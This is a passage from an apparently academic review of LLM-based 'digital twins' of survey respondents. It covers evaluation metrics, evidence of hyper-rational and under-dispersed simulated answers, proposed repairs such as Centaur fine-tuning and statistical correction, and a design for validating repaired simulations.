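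A twin agrees with a maximiser on all ten cards and with a matcher on seven. That makes 360 + 448 = 808 agreements out of 1,000, or 81%. But only 36% of the twins use the same strategy as the person they simulate. The twins' expected winnings average $700, while the people's average 0.36 × $700 + 0.64 × $580 = $623.

The 81% can be compared with the results of two better simulations. One has the right mix of 36 maximisers and 64 matchers but assigns the strategies to people at random. The other gives each twin the strategy of the person it simulates. If all matchers put their three 2s in random places, two matchers agree on any given card with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

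| Simulation | Cards that agree | Strategies that agree | Average expected winnings | Correlation with people | Ratio of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every twin maximises | 81% | 36% | $700 | Undefined | 0 |
| Right mix, assigned at random | 69% | 54% | $623 | About 0 | 1 |
| Right strategy for each person | 73% | 100% | $623 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns use the number of 1s that each person or twin wrote. Guessing 1 on every card is the worst simulation, but it gets the best score when guesses are compared card by card. Most people guess 1 on any given card, so no other fixed set of ten guesses would agree with them more often. A twin that correctly includes three 2s loses points unless it puts them on the same cards as its person. Real matchers rarely start with a 2, so two of them would agree slightly more than 58% of the time, but the difference is too small to change the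 ranking.

A researcher can avoid this problem by scoring the number of 1s instead of each card. If the score is 100% minus the average error in that number, as a percentage of the ten cards, the three simulations get 81%, 86% and 100%.

### What the four measures capture

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used four measures to compare twins with people.

Individual accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between a twin's answer and its person's, with the gap measured as a fraction of the range of possible answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 for a person who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. If people's answers are close together, a twin can score well without reflecting anything about its person.

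Correlation across people measures, for each question, whether people with higher answers have twins with higher answers. Its formula divides by the spread of the twins' answers, so it is undefined when the twins all give the same answer. Correlation also ignores errors that all the twins share. If two people answer 2 and 4 and their twins answer 3 and 5, the twins are in the right order but each is off by one. If both twins answered 3, each would still be off by one, but you couldn't tell from their answers which person scored higher.

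The difference in means is the gap between the twins' average answer and the people's average answer, divided by the standard deviation of the people's answers. In the card example, the twins write ten 1s and people write 8.08 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.44, so the difference is 1.33 standard deviations.

The ratio of spreads is the twins' standard deviation divided by the people's. A ratio below 1 means under-dispersion, and in the example the ratio is 0. A ratio of 1 doesn't show that each twin answered as its own person did, since the simulation with randomly assigned strategies also has a ratio of 1.

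Toubia and colleagues reported accuracy for their survey, scoring yes-or-no choices by whether they matched the person's answer. Averaged over 17 tasks, the twins scored 71.7% and people's own repeated answers scored 81.7%, so the twins were 88% as accurate as the people. Random guessing scored 59.2%, which is 72% of the human figure. The twins' gain over random guessing was only 56% as large as the gain for people's repeated answers.

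Zhang and Ma found similar accuracy with their six models, between 67.8% and 72.0%, while most correlations across people were below 0.30. Correlations across questions for the same person were much higher, but high correlations are easier to achieve there because nearly everyone gives high answers to some questions.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated answers. By its criteria, 35 papers tested only whether average answers were right, and 11 tested the distribution of answers. The other six compared individual people with their simulations across several questions, but they used averaged scores that could be high even if every simulated person gave the same answer.

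They then tried giving everyone the same answer, predicting each person's response from the average of the other participants' responses. This beat the language models by 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points in all four data sets. The result shows that a good accuracy score is no evidence that a simulation has captured anything about individuals. The method isn't a practical substitute for a model, because it requires human answers to the same question.

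Random variation in people's answers can't explain most of the models' errors either. In the *Twin-2K-500* data, where people answered the same questions twice, about 61% of the variation around the average answer was stable, while the twins' predictions accounted for about 5%.

### Nineteen new studies

The largest direct test of digital twins used the same panel of people. Peng and colleagues invited them back between April and June 2025 for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, hidden fees and sharing news. The studies had 164 outcomes, and 1,784 people took part in at least one study. The twins ran on GPT-4.1, and other models and settings did little better.

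These twins had two advantages over the ones that first played the card game. Their personas also contained the answers that Toubia and colleagues had held back, including each person's guesses on the cards or the die, and the prompt told the model to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases".

| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
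| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Answers to more than 500 questions therefore improved accuracy by only 0.014 over a prompt with no personal information. They did more to help tell people apart, but the correlation was still low, at about 0.20. If answers follow bell curves, twins with this correlation would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

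The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In the analysis by Ahn and colleagues, the spread of the twins' answers in these studies was typically 0.63 times the spread of people's. The typical ratio was 0.99 in an older set of simulated answers to an American election survey, so under-dispersion isn't inevitable, but it is common. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) also reports under-dispersion on questions about trust in health care, where the twins expressed much less distrust than people did on some items.

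The twins' average also differed from people's, by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome, which is roughly the error one would expect from asking only eight to ten people. The uniform maximising on the cards is thus an extreme case of two general problems, too little variation and a shifted average.

### Too well informed

Peng and colleagues call the twins' tendency to know more and choose more correctly than people hyper-rationality. The clearest evidence comes from a study of fees, such as hotel resort fees. Four hundred people picked the right definition 52% of the time, while their twins did so 99.9% of the time.

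The same people and twins then rated how fair the fees were on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were almost identical, at 3.28 for people and 3.27 for twins, but the twins' ratings had half the spread. Errors on individual fees also cancelled out in the averages. Twins rated ticket delivery fees higher than people did, at 3.61 compared with 2.56, and rated toll transponder fees lower by almost as much. People saw the correct definition of each fee before rating it, so the match may not hold for customers who don't know what they are paying for.

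In a study of how people use numbers, the twins' answers were nearly as uniform as those on the cards. One question tested whether respondents would make a rough estimate from incomplete information, which the researchers considered the better response. Of 1,323 people, 59.4% chose to estimate, while all but one of the twins did. On another question, 71.5% of people and 99.8% of the twins drew together the evidence about a struggling company instead of just summarising it.

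Yet when people and their twins rated their own quantitative and intuitive habits, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.5, far above the average for the 19 studies. The twins partly captured how people describe their thinking, but not how people respond to a problem. This may be a general weakness of the method, because a persona consists largely of self-descriptions.

Other evidence for hyper-rationality is less convincing. Twins were more likely than people to say that they used Netflix and TikTok strategically, for instance by rating a film to influence later recommendations. But respondents could tick as many boxes as they liked on these questions, and twins may tick more in general. When asked which controls they wanted over recommendations, twins chose about 4.9 options and people about 2. Twins also reported giving more "likes" under social pressure, which does not suggest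 that they are more rational.

Another study tested the attraction effect, in which people choose a product more often when the options include a clearly worse version of it. People showed the effect and the twins did not. But the twins chose the target product far more often than people did overall, so there was less room for the worse version to raise that rate.

### Two default effects

Many people accept whichever option applies if they do nothing. Peng and colleagues tested this default effect on 600 people and their twins in two scenarios. One used the original wording of a famous 2003 experiment on organ donation. The other came from a published study of green energy, but the researchers changed the energy companies' names.

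The table shows how many times higher the odds of choosing an option were when it was the default. A value of 1 means the default had no effect. These ratios follow from the coefficients that Peng and colleagues report.

| Scenario | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Organ donation, original wording | 1.2 (not significant) | 6.3 |
| Green energy, new company names | 2.7 | 1.3 (not significant) |

The twins reproduced the published result for organ donation, but the people they imitated did not. When donation was the default, 88% of the twins and 61% of the people chose to be donors. The twins also missed the effect that those people did show.

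The researchers suspect that the model had learned the famous result from its training data. This is plausible, but the scenarios differ in more than fame, changing the company names does fairly little to disguise a scenario, and two scenarios are too few to confirm this explanation. Still, the results show that a successful replication of a classic experiment can be misleading, because the twins may be reproducing the literature instead of the people.

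The literature on matching had no such effect on the twins' card guesses. One difference is that a model can reproduce the published behaviour of accepting a default without giving a wrong answer.

### What the simulation can't test

Suppose a school wants to know whether a short lesson on probability helps people with problems like the card game. If the lesson turned every matcher in the stylised example into a maximiser, average expected winnings would rise by 0.64 × $120 = $76.80. The twins already maximise, so a trial on them would show no gain, and a school that relied on it would wrongly reject the lesson.

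The same ceiling would hide the effects of incentives, reminders and clearer wording. More people maximised in Rubinstein's envelope problem when they were told it was a test and advised to reconsider, but twins that already maximise would show no improvement. They could reveal only changes that make choices worse.

A uniform simulation also can't identify who would benefit from the lesson, which is worth $120 to a matcher and nothing to a maximiser. A school with limited places would want to find the matchers, but the simulation contains none, so it can't show whether matching is related to age, education or anything else.

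A twin that always maximises would also make more errors for some groups than for others. If people of high ability have a 45% chance of maximising and people of low ability 28%, as estimated earlier, the twin would agree with the first group on about 84% of cards and with the second on 78%. In the 19 studies, Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. Hyper-rationality may partly explain this, though they did not test it.

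Simulations used for consumer protection have a similar problem. If a regulator used the twins from the fee study to test a rule on clearer labels, the simulated customers would already understand nearly every fee. The simulation would therefore underestimate both the harm from confusing labels and the benefit of better ones.

In other cases, a simulation can make an ineffective measure look effective. For one of the 19 studies, 1,003 people said how likely they were to share true and false entertainment headlines. Some had first rated the accuracy of other headlines, a task that had made people more discerning about political news in earlier research. Among twins, the task widened the gap in likelihood of sharing between true and false headlines by 0.61 points on a six-point scale. Among people, the change was 0.05 points, which was not significant.

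So there is no simple correction, such as assuming that every real effect is larger than the simulated one. Experts can't reliably adjust by intuition either. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly researchers and managers, to predict five of the treatment effects. The uncertainty range around their average prediction contained the effect for people in all five cases, but the effect for twins in only two.

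Using twins to plan a study is also risky, because the number of participants needed to detect a given difference grows with the square of the standard deviation. If the twins' standard deviation is 0.63 times that of people, a researcher who relies on them will recruit only about 40% of the participants needed. On the card problem, the same calculation would give a sample of one participant.

### Uses that suffer less

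Uniform maximising does less harm when a researcher needs only a rough ranking of questions or options. Across 133 questions from the 19 studies, Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between people's and twins' average answers. In a study of online advertising, twins and people ranked practices similarly by how much they invade privacy, even though each twin's ratings were almost unrelated to those of the person it simulated. A company could use such a ranking to choose which five of fifty ideas to test on people.

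A simulation can also preserve relationships between stated tastes. People who scored higher on a scale of consumer minimalism preferred sparsely furnished rooms, and so did their twins. This was a fairly easy test, because each twin's persona included the person's earlier answers to the same scale. The twins also liked the sparse rooms more than the people did.

Some individual predictions may be useful when nobody has yet answered the question. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on real answers to each outcome, using the same personal information, and it took answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation. Twins can therefore save some work in a first attempt to sort people, although that model's correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650 people.

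The evidence on which subjects are safe to simulate is mixed. In *Twin-2K-500*, Ahn and colleagues found that twins captured individual differences much better on questions about policy support than on other questions. In the 19 studies, however, correlations were lower for political outcomes than for others. Researchers would therefore need to check each use against human answers instead of relying on a list of approved topics.

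### Advisers instead of stand-ins

Peng and colleagues suggest that digital twins may be more useful as "well-informed advisors" than as copies of people. A twin that guesses ten 1s spoils the simulation, but the same answer is worth an average of $120 as advice to someone who would otherwise match. A twin's knowledge of hotel fees would also help a customer.

The case is strongest when the persona has little effect on the best choice. Ten 1s is the best answer for anyone who wants to win as much as possible, so a model could recommend it without 500 answers about the person. A personal adviser is more valuable when the best choice depends on taste, as it does when deciding how much risk to take with savings. The adviser then has to know how this person differs from others, and the first twins' unanimous choice on the Allais problem suggests that twins are poor at that.

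An adviser could also pass on the model's leanings as if they were the person's. Compared with the people they represented, the twins in the 19 studies were more accepting of hiring algorithms and saw online advertising as less of a threat to privacy. Someone who asked such a twin whether to share personal data might get an answer that reflects the model's leanings but is presented as their own view.

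None of the 19 studies tested twins as advisers. A test would need to measure whether the advice improves the choices of real people rather than twins. Even good advice may not change what people do, since a description of maximising didn't persuade most of the matchers in the marble studies.

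## Ways to restore the human mix of strategies

A researcher who wants the twins to stand in for people, rather than give advice, needs some of them to match probabilities. Proposed repairs include richer prompts, different settings, extra training on human choices, induced emotions and statistical correction afterwards. Only two repairs have separate results on the card problem, a change of model and a default temperature above zero. Neither helped, as twins on six other models at default settings still maximised almost every time. The evidence on the other repairs comes from other tasks.

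### Different prompts

Toubia and colleagues tried twelve ways of building their twins. The table gives the accuracy of nine, averaged over 17 tasks.

| What the researchers changed | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all answers as plain text, temperature 0) | GPT-4.1-mini | 71.7% |
| Temperature of 0.7 | GPT-4.1-mini | 71.2% |
| Reasoning before each answer | GPT-4.1-mini | 70.4% |
| Repeating each question before answering it | GPT-4.1-mini | 70.5% |
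| Answers as structured data | GPT-4.1-mini | 70.5% |
| Answers as structured data | GPT-4.1 | 71.1% |
| A short summary of the person | GPT-4.1-mini | 68.0% |
| Answers as plain text | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.4% |
| Extra training on 500 participants' answers | GPT-4.1-mini | 69.6% |

The other three scored between 67.9% and 71.9%. None came near the 81.7% that people reached when they answered the same questions again.

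These averages can't show whether any variant produced matchers. They might even hide a success, because the researchers scored the card problem guess by guess. In the stylised population of 36 maximisers and 64 matchers, giving every twin the right strategy lowers agreement on single cards from 81% to 73%. That would lower the average across all 17 tasks by about half a percentage point, so choosing the variant with the highest average accuracy would slightly favour one that kept the maximisers.

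Giving the model more information about the person doesn't seem to help much either. Binz and colleagues put a short interview about the person's background before each transcript in their collection of experiments, adding clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores where they had them. The effect on predictions of that person's responses was negligible, ranging from *d* = −0.02 to 0.02. It was also small for base models and for experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

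A persona could not easily help in that test, because the model could also see the person's earlier choices in the same session. Someone's first fifty choices may predict the next one better than their age and education do. A twin facing the card problem has no earlier choices to use, so a persona could help more there. But when Peng and colleagues cut their personas from about 128,000 characters to 13,000, the twins did about as well, so a shortage of text is probably not the main problem.

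Zhang and Ma suggest some prompts they haven't tried, such as telling the model how the population answers, showing it similar examples or asking for an intuitive answer. Telling the model how the population answers could backfire, because each separate call would still have the same most probable answer. If every twin's prompt included the population figures (36% of people maximise and most others match), the whole simulated population might switch from maximising to matching. Asking for an intuitive answer has the same weakness unless the model applies the instruction to some people more than others.

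### Temperature and choice of model

In the 19 new studies, twins on GPT-4.1 did slightly better at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Their average correlation with people was 0.232 rather than 0.197, and their accuracy was 0.752 rather than 0.748. Random noise in the answers at 0.7 would lower both figures. If noise were the only difference, the drop in correlation would mean that noise made up a little over a quarter of the variation in the twins' answers at 0.7.

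Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to fill in participants' masked answers to the original survey. None did significantly better than plain GPT-4.1, and the fine-tuned version became worse at following instructions about the format of its replies.

Raising the temperature can bring a simulation's average and spread close to people's without restoring their mix of strategies. People in the stylised population write 8.08 ones on average. Suppose a researcher raises the temperature until each twin writes a 1 with probability 0.808 on every card, independently of its other guesses. The average then matches exactly, and the standard deviation is 1.25, close to people's 1.44. But only 12% of the twins write ten 1s and 19% write exactly seven. Another 58% write eight or nine, which nobody in the stylised population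 does. Chance alone decides which twins end up in which group, so a school still can't use the simulation to decide whom to teach.

### Training on human choices

A more direct approach is to train a model on the choices people made. Binz and Schulz (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Turning Large Language Models into Cognitive Models*, using LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta. They left LLaMA unchanged, gave it the text of each decision, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the person's choice from the activations in LLaMA's last layer.

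The study used more than a million choices between described gambles and 67,200 choices in a two-armed bandit called the horizon task. In the bandit, the original model gave the options people chose a typical probability of 50%, which is chance level. The fitted version gave them 68%, and a specialised psychological model gave them 65%.

When Binz and Schulz had the fitted version play the tasks, it fell short of always taking the best option by about as much as people did.

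| Average loss per choice | People | Original LLaMA | Fitted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described gambles | 1.24 | 1.85 | 1.35 |
| Horizon task | 2.33 | 7.21 | 2.38 |

Fitting to human data made the model choose better in both tasks, but on the card problem twins need to move from the best answer towards a common mistake. There is some evidence that fitting can produce this kind of change too. In a third task, which Binz and Schulz kept out of the fitting, people choose between an option with stated odds and one with a list of past results, and they tend to overvalue the stated odds. The model did this only after it was fitted.

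The fitted version could also capture differences between people. Adding a separate adjustment for each participant raised the typical probability in the horizon task from 68% to 70%. But each adjustment came from the participant's own choices in the same task, which a digital twin normally doesn't have.

Centaur applies the idea on a much larger scale. It is Llama 3.1 70B trained further on about ten million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* lists bandits, described gambles, the Iowa Gambling Task and a weather prediction task among the training data. None of the listed experiments is named as a card or die prediction problem with stated odds.

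*Centaur* (2024) reports the closest result to a restored human mix of strategies. In the two-step task, a first choice usually leads to one of two second choices, but sometimes to the other. Some players repeat whichever first choice was followed by a reward, while others also consider how the first step leads to the second. Playing on its own, Centaur simulated players of both kinds and others in between, like those in a human population. However, its training data included several versions of the two-step task, so the task was not new to it.

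*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) is less favourable, finding that Centaur predicts people's choices well but generates behaviour that differs systematically from theirs. These are separate skills because a model predicting the next choice in a real transcript is corrected at every step by what the person did. When it plays alone, it builds on its own output, so even a slight excess tendency to repeat the last choice can grow into a long run.

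### Why two tests of Centaur disagree

Binz and colleagues' collection includes Centaur's training data, but they also tested Centaur on experiments it hadn't seen. On these, its predictions improved by an average of *d* = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This estimate is imprecise, but it is about twice the average loss from instruction tuning or reasoning training. However, Peng and colleagues found that twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1.

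Part of the disagreement arises because the two teams compared Centaur with different models. The gain of 0.28 appears to be relative to the Llama model Centaur was built from. In the 19 studies, Centaur was also more accurate than that Llama model, and it fell short only against GPT-4.1, a stronger model. Training on human choices may therefore have helped in both tests, but not enough to make up for starting from a weaker model.

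The two tests also gave Centaur different tasks. In the first, it assigned a probability to one human response at a time, in the transcript format it was trained on. In the second, it had to answer several survey questions at once, in a data format, from a summary of the person. Peng and colleagues point out that Centaur never learned to use such summaries, and that the survey topics may have been far from its training data.

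They also set the temperature to zero, which discards much of what Centaur is meant to have learned, namely how often people choose each option. On the card problem, even a perfect model of the population would then write ten 1s every time.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur in a way that suits it better. The researchers used it to simulate 25 participants in each experiment, sampling one choice at a time at a temperature of 1 and keeping to the format of its training data. They then checked the theories they derived from these choices against ten experiments with real people. None of these studies gave Centaur the card problem in this way. Doing so would take little effort and would show whether training on other human choices is enough to produce matchers.

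### Fear and anger

People don't always decide calmly, so another idea is to give the model an emotion. Tak and colleagues tried this on a small Qwen3 model, either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by adding a pattern of numbers associated with it to the model's internal activity. The model had to choose between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble.

Fear makes people more cautious and anger makes them take more risks. Prompting the model with these emotions shifted its choices in the same directions, but much too far. With fear prompts, it almost never gambled, however good the odds, and with anger prompts, it gambled even when the certain amount was worth more. Milder wording didn't reliably help. Changing the model's internal activity shifted its choices more gradually, and they still depended on the payoffs, but the effects were smaller and less reliable.

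Even the right amount of fear is unlikely to produce matching, because the best guess on the cards doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. Emotion did make the model slightly less consistent in tests of rational choice, so strong fear might produce a few 2s. Those 2s would be more like the noise from a high sampling temperature than the choices of a person who plans seven 1s and three 2s.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

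Statistical correction uses a sample of people's real answers to adjust the model's answers, without changing the model. Zhang and Ma tested this on the twins' answers to a 44-question personality test.

The first method adjusted the twins' answers to each question to match the distribution of answers in the human sample. This lowered the correlation with individual people for every model. The second method estimated the average error on each question from 10%, 25% or 50% of the participants, then used that estimate to correct the twins of the remaining participants. It removed nearly all the error in average personality scores but hardly changed how well the twins' answers distinguished between people on single questions. A version that also used the twin's original answer better reproduced each person's pattern of high and low answers across questions.

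If the twins all write ten 1s on the card problem, their original answers don't show which of them should be matchers. The first method then has to choose at random which 36% keep that answer and which become matchers. This produces the right mix but gives only 54% of twins the right strategy. The second method would lower every twin's count of 1s from 10 to 8.08, which is not a possible answer because the count must be a whole number.

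All the information about the mix would come from the human sample, which needs to be fairly large. With 100 people, the estimated share of maximisers has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 points takes about 350 people. The correction also applies only to the situation in which those people answered. A school testing a lesson on probability would need to collect new human answers after the lesson, and would then have little use for the twins.

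### Simulating people who know less

Researchers who build simulated pupils face much the same problem, since teachers can't usefully practise on a pupil who is always right. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compared real fifth-graders, who are about ten years old, with six models told to answer as fifth-graders. The pupils got 69% of the answers right, while the models got between 96% and 99%. The newest model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored highest. Random guessing was closer to the pupils than any of the models were, by a standard measure of the distance between two distributions.

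Asking a model to act less skilled can also produce the wrong kind of mistake. In *SWIM* (2026), which simulates student essays, prompted models imitated weak writers mainly with spelling and capitalisation errors, and their sentences were too simple. Models trained on student essays came closer on sentence structure but made too few errors. A twin told to be careless with the cards might scatter 2s at random, whereas most real matchers in the student studies wrote exactly the right number of 2s.

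Matching starts from a correct forecast of the totals, so a simulated matcher must keep that forecasting skill while failing to maximise. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) argues for similar control over simulated students, which should keep some skills while losing others.

In *HACHIMI-II* (2026), the model predicts what a learner will do from an explicit description of how that learner behaves, instead of acting as the learner. For example, a pupil may work out the average speed of a journey by averaging two speeds. To predict this, the model has to know both the correct method and where the pupil departs from it, so its knowledge helps the prediction instead of leaking into the answer. The same approach could work for the cards if the description said that the person tends to turn forecasts into guesses. Someone would still have to find out which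 people do this, and the twins' personas contain only weak clues.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) proposes having a base model suggest an answer and a second model estimate how likely the simulated person would be to know the fact or method behind it. The program then accepts the answer with that probability. In the card task, it could accept ten 1s 45% of the time for someone of high ability and 28% for someone of low ability, following the rough estimate from the student studies. The program would make the random choice outside the models, which avoids their difficulty with mixing strategies.

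This idea fits the card problem best, but its designers are still exploring it and report no results. It depends on accurate probabilities, and models have tended to overestimate how rational people are. The program would also need a realistic replacement after rejecting ten 1s. Base models may be able to supply one, since they reproduce many typical human errors, though less often than people make them.

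### How to test a repaired simulation

A convincing test should disguise the problem, for example as guessing which of two piers a ferry will leave from. The numbers should allow exact matching. If the ferry has a 75% chance of leaving from the north pier each day, independent of other days, a matcher would guess north for nine of twelve departures. A second version could use ten departures, with a 60% chance for one pier and 40% for the other.

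Half the participants, along with their twins, should see the more likely pier listed second, because models may favour whichever option is listed first. When Foster had models play a game at a temperature of 1, all six that reasoned before answering favoured the letter listed first, choosing it 61% to 82% of the time.

People should answer the same questions as the simulation, word for word and in the same weeks. The researchers would need one group of people for adjusting the repair and a second group, of about 400 per version, whose answers stay sealed until the simulation is final. The second group should answer again two weeks later to show how stable each person's strategy is.

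The main comparison should use whole sets of guesses. For each version, the researchers would work out the shares of people and of twins that maximise, over-match, match exactly or do something else. They could then add up the sizes of the differences between these shares and divide by two, which gives 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. Two separate groups of 400 people would typically differ by about 0.03. In the stylised card example, twins that all maximise are 0.64 away from people. The noisy twins with the correct average are 0.69 away, so by this measure the higher temperature makes the simulation slightly worse. The researchers should also compare the order of the guesses.

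To check separately whether each twin uses the same strategy as its own participant, the researchers could shuffle the twins among the participants many times and measure how often strategies agree by chance. In the card example, they would agree 54% of the time for a simulation with the right mix. A repair that matches twins to their own participants no more often than chance may be good enough for estimating averages, but not for identifying which strategy a particular person uses.

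The simulation's answers should also change when a change to the question alters people's answers. James and Koehler found far less matching when people predicted ten different games once each instead of one game ten times, so the researchers could run both versions with new people and new twins. A simulation that assigns 64% of twins to matching regardless of the question would pass the first comparison but fail this one.

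The researchers should decide in advance what counts as a pass, and save every reply, including any the program rejects. They would also have to repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) likewise says that any simulator of behaviour needs continual calibration against human data it hasn't seen.
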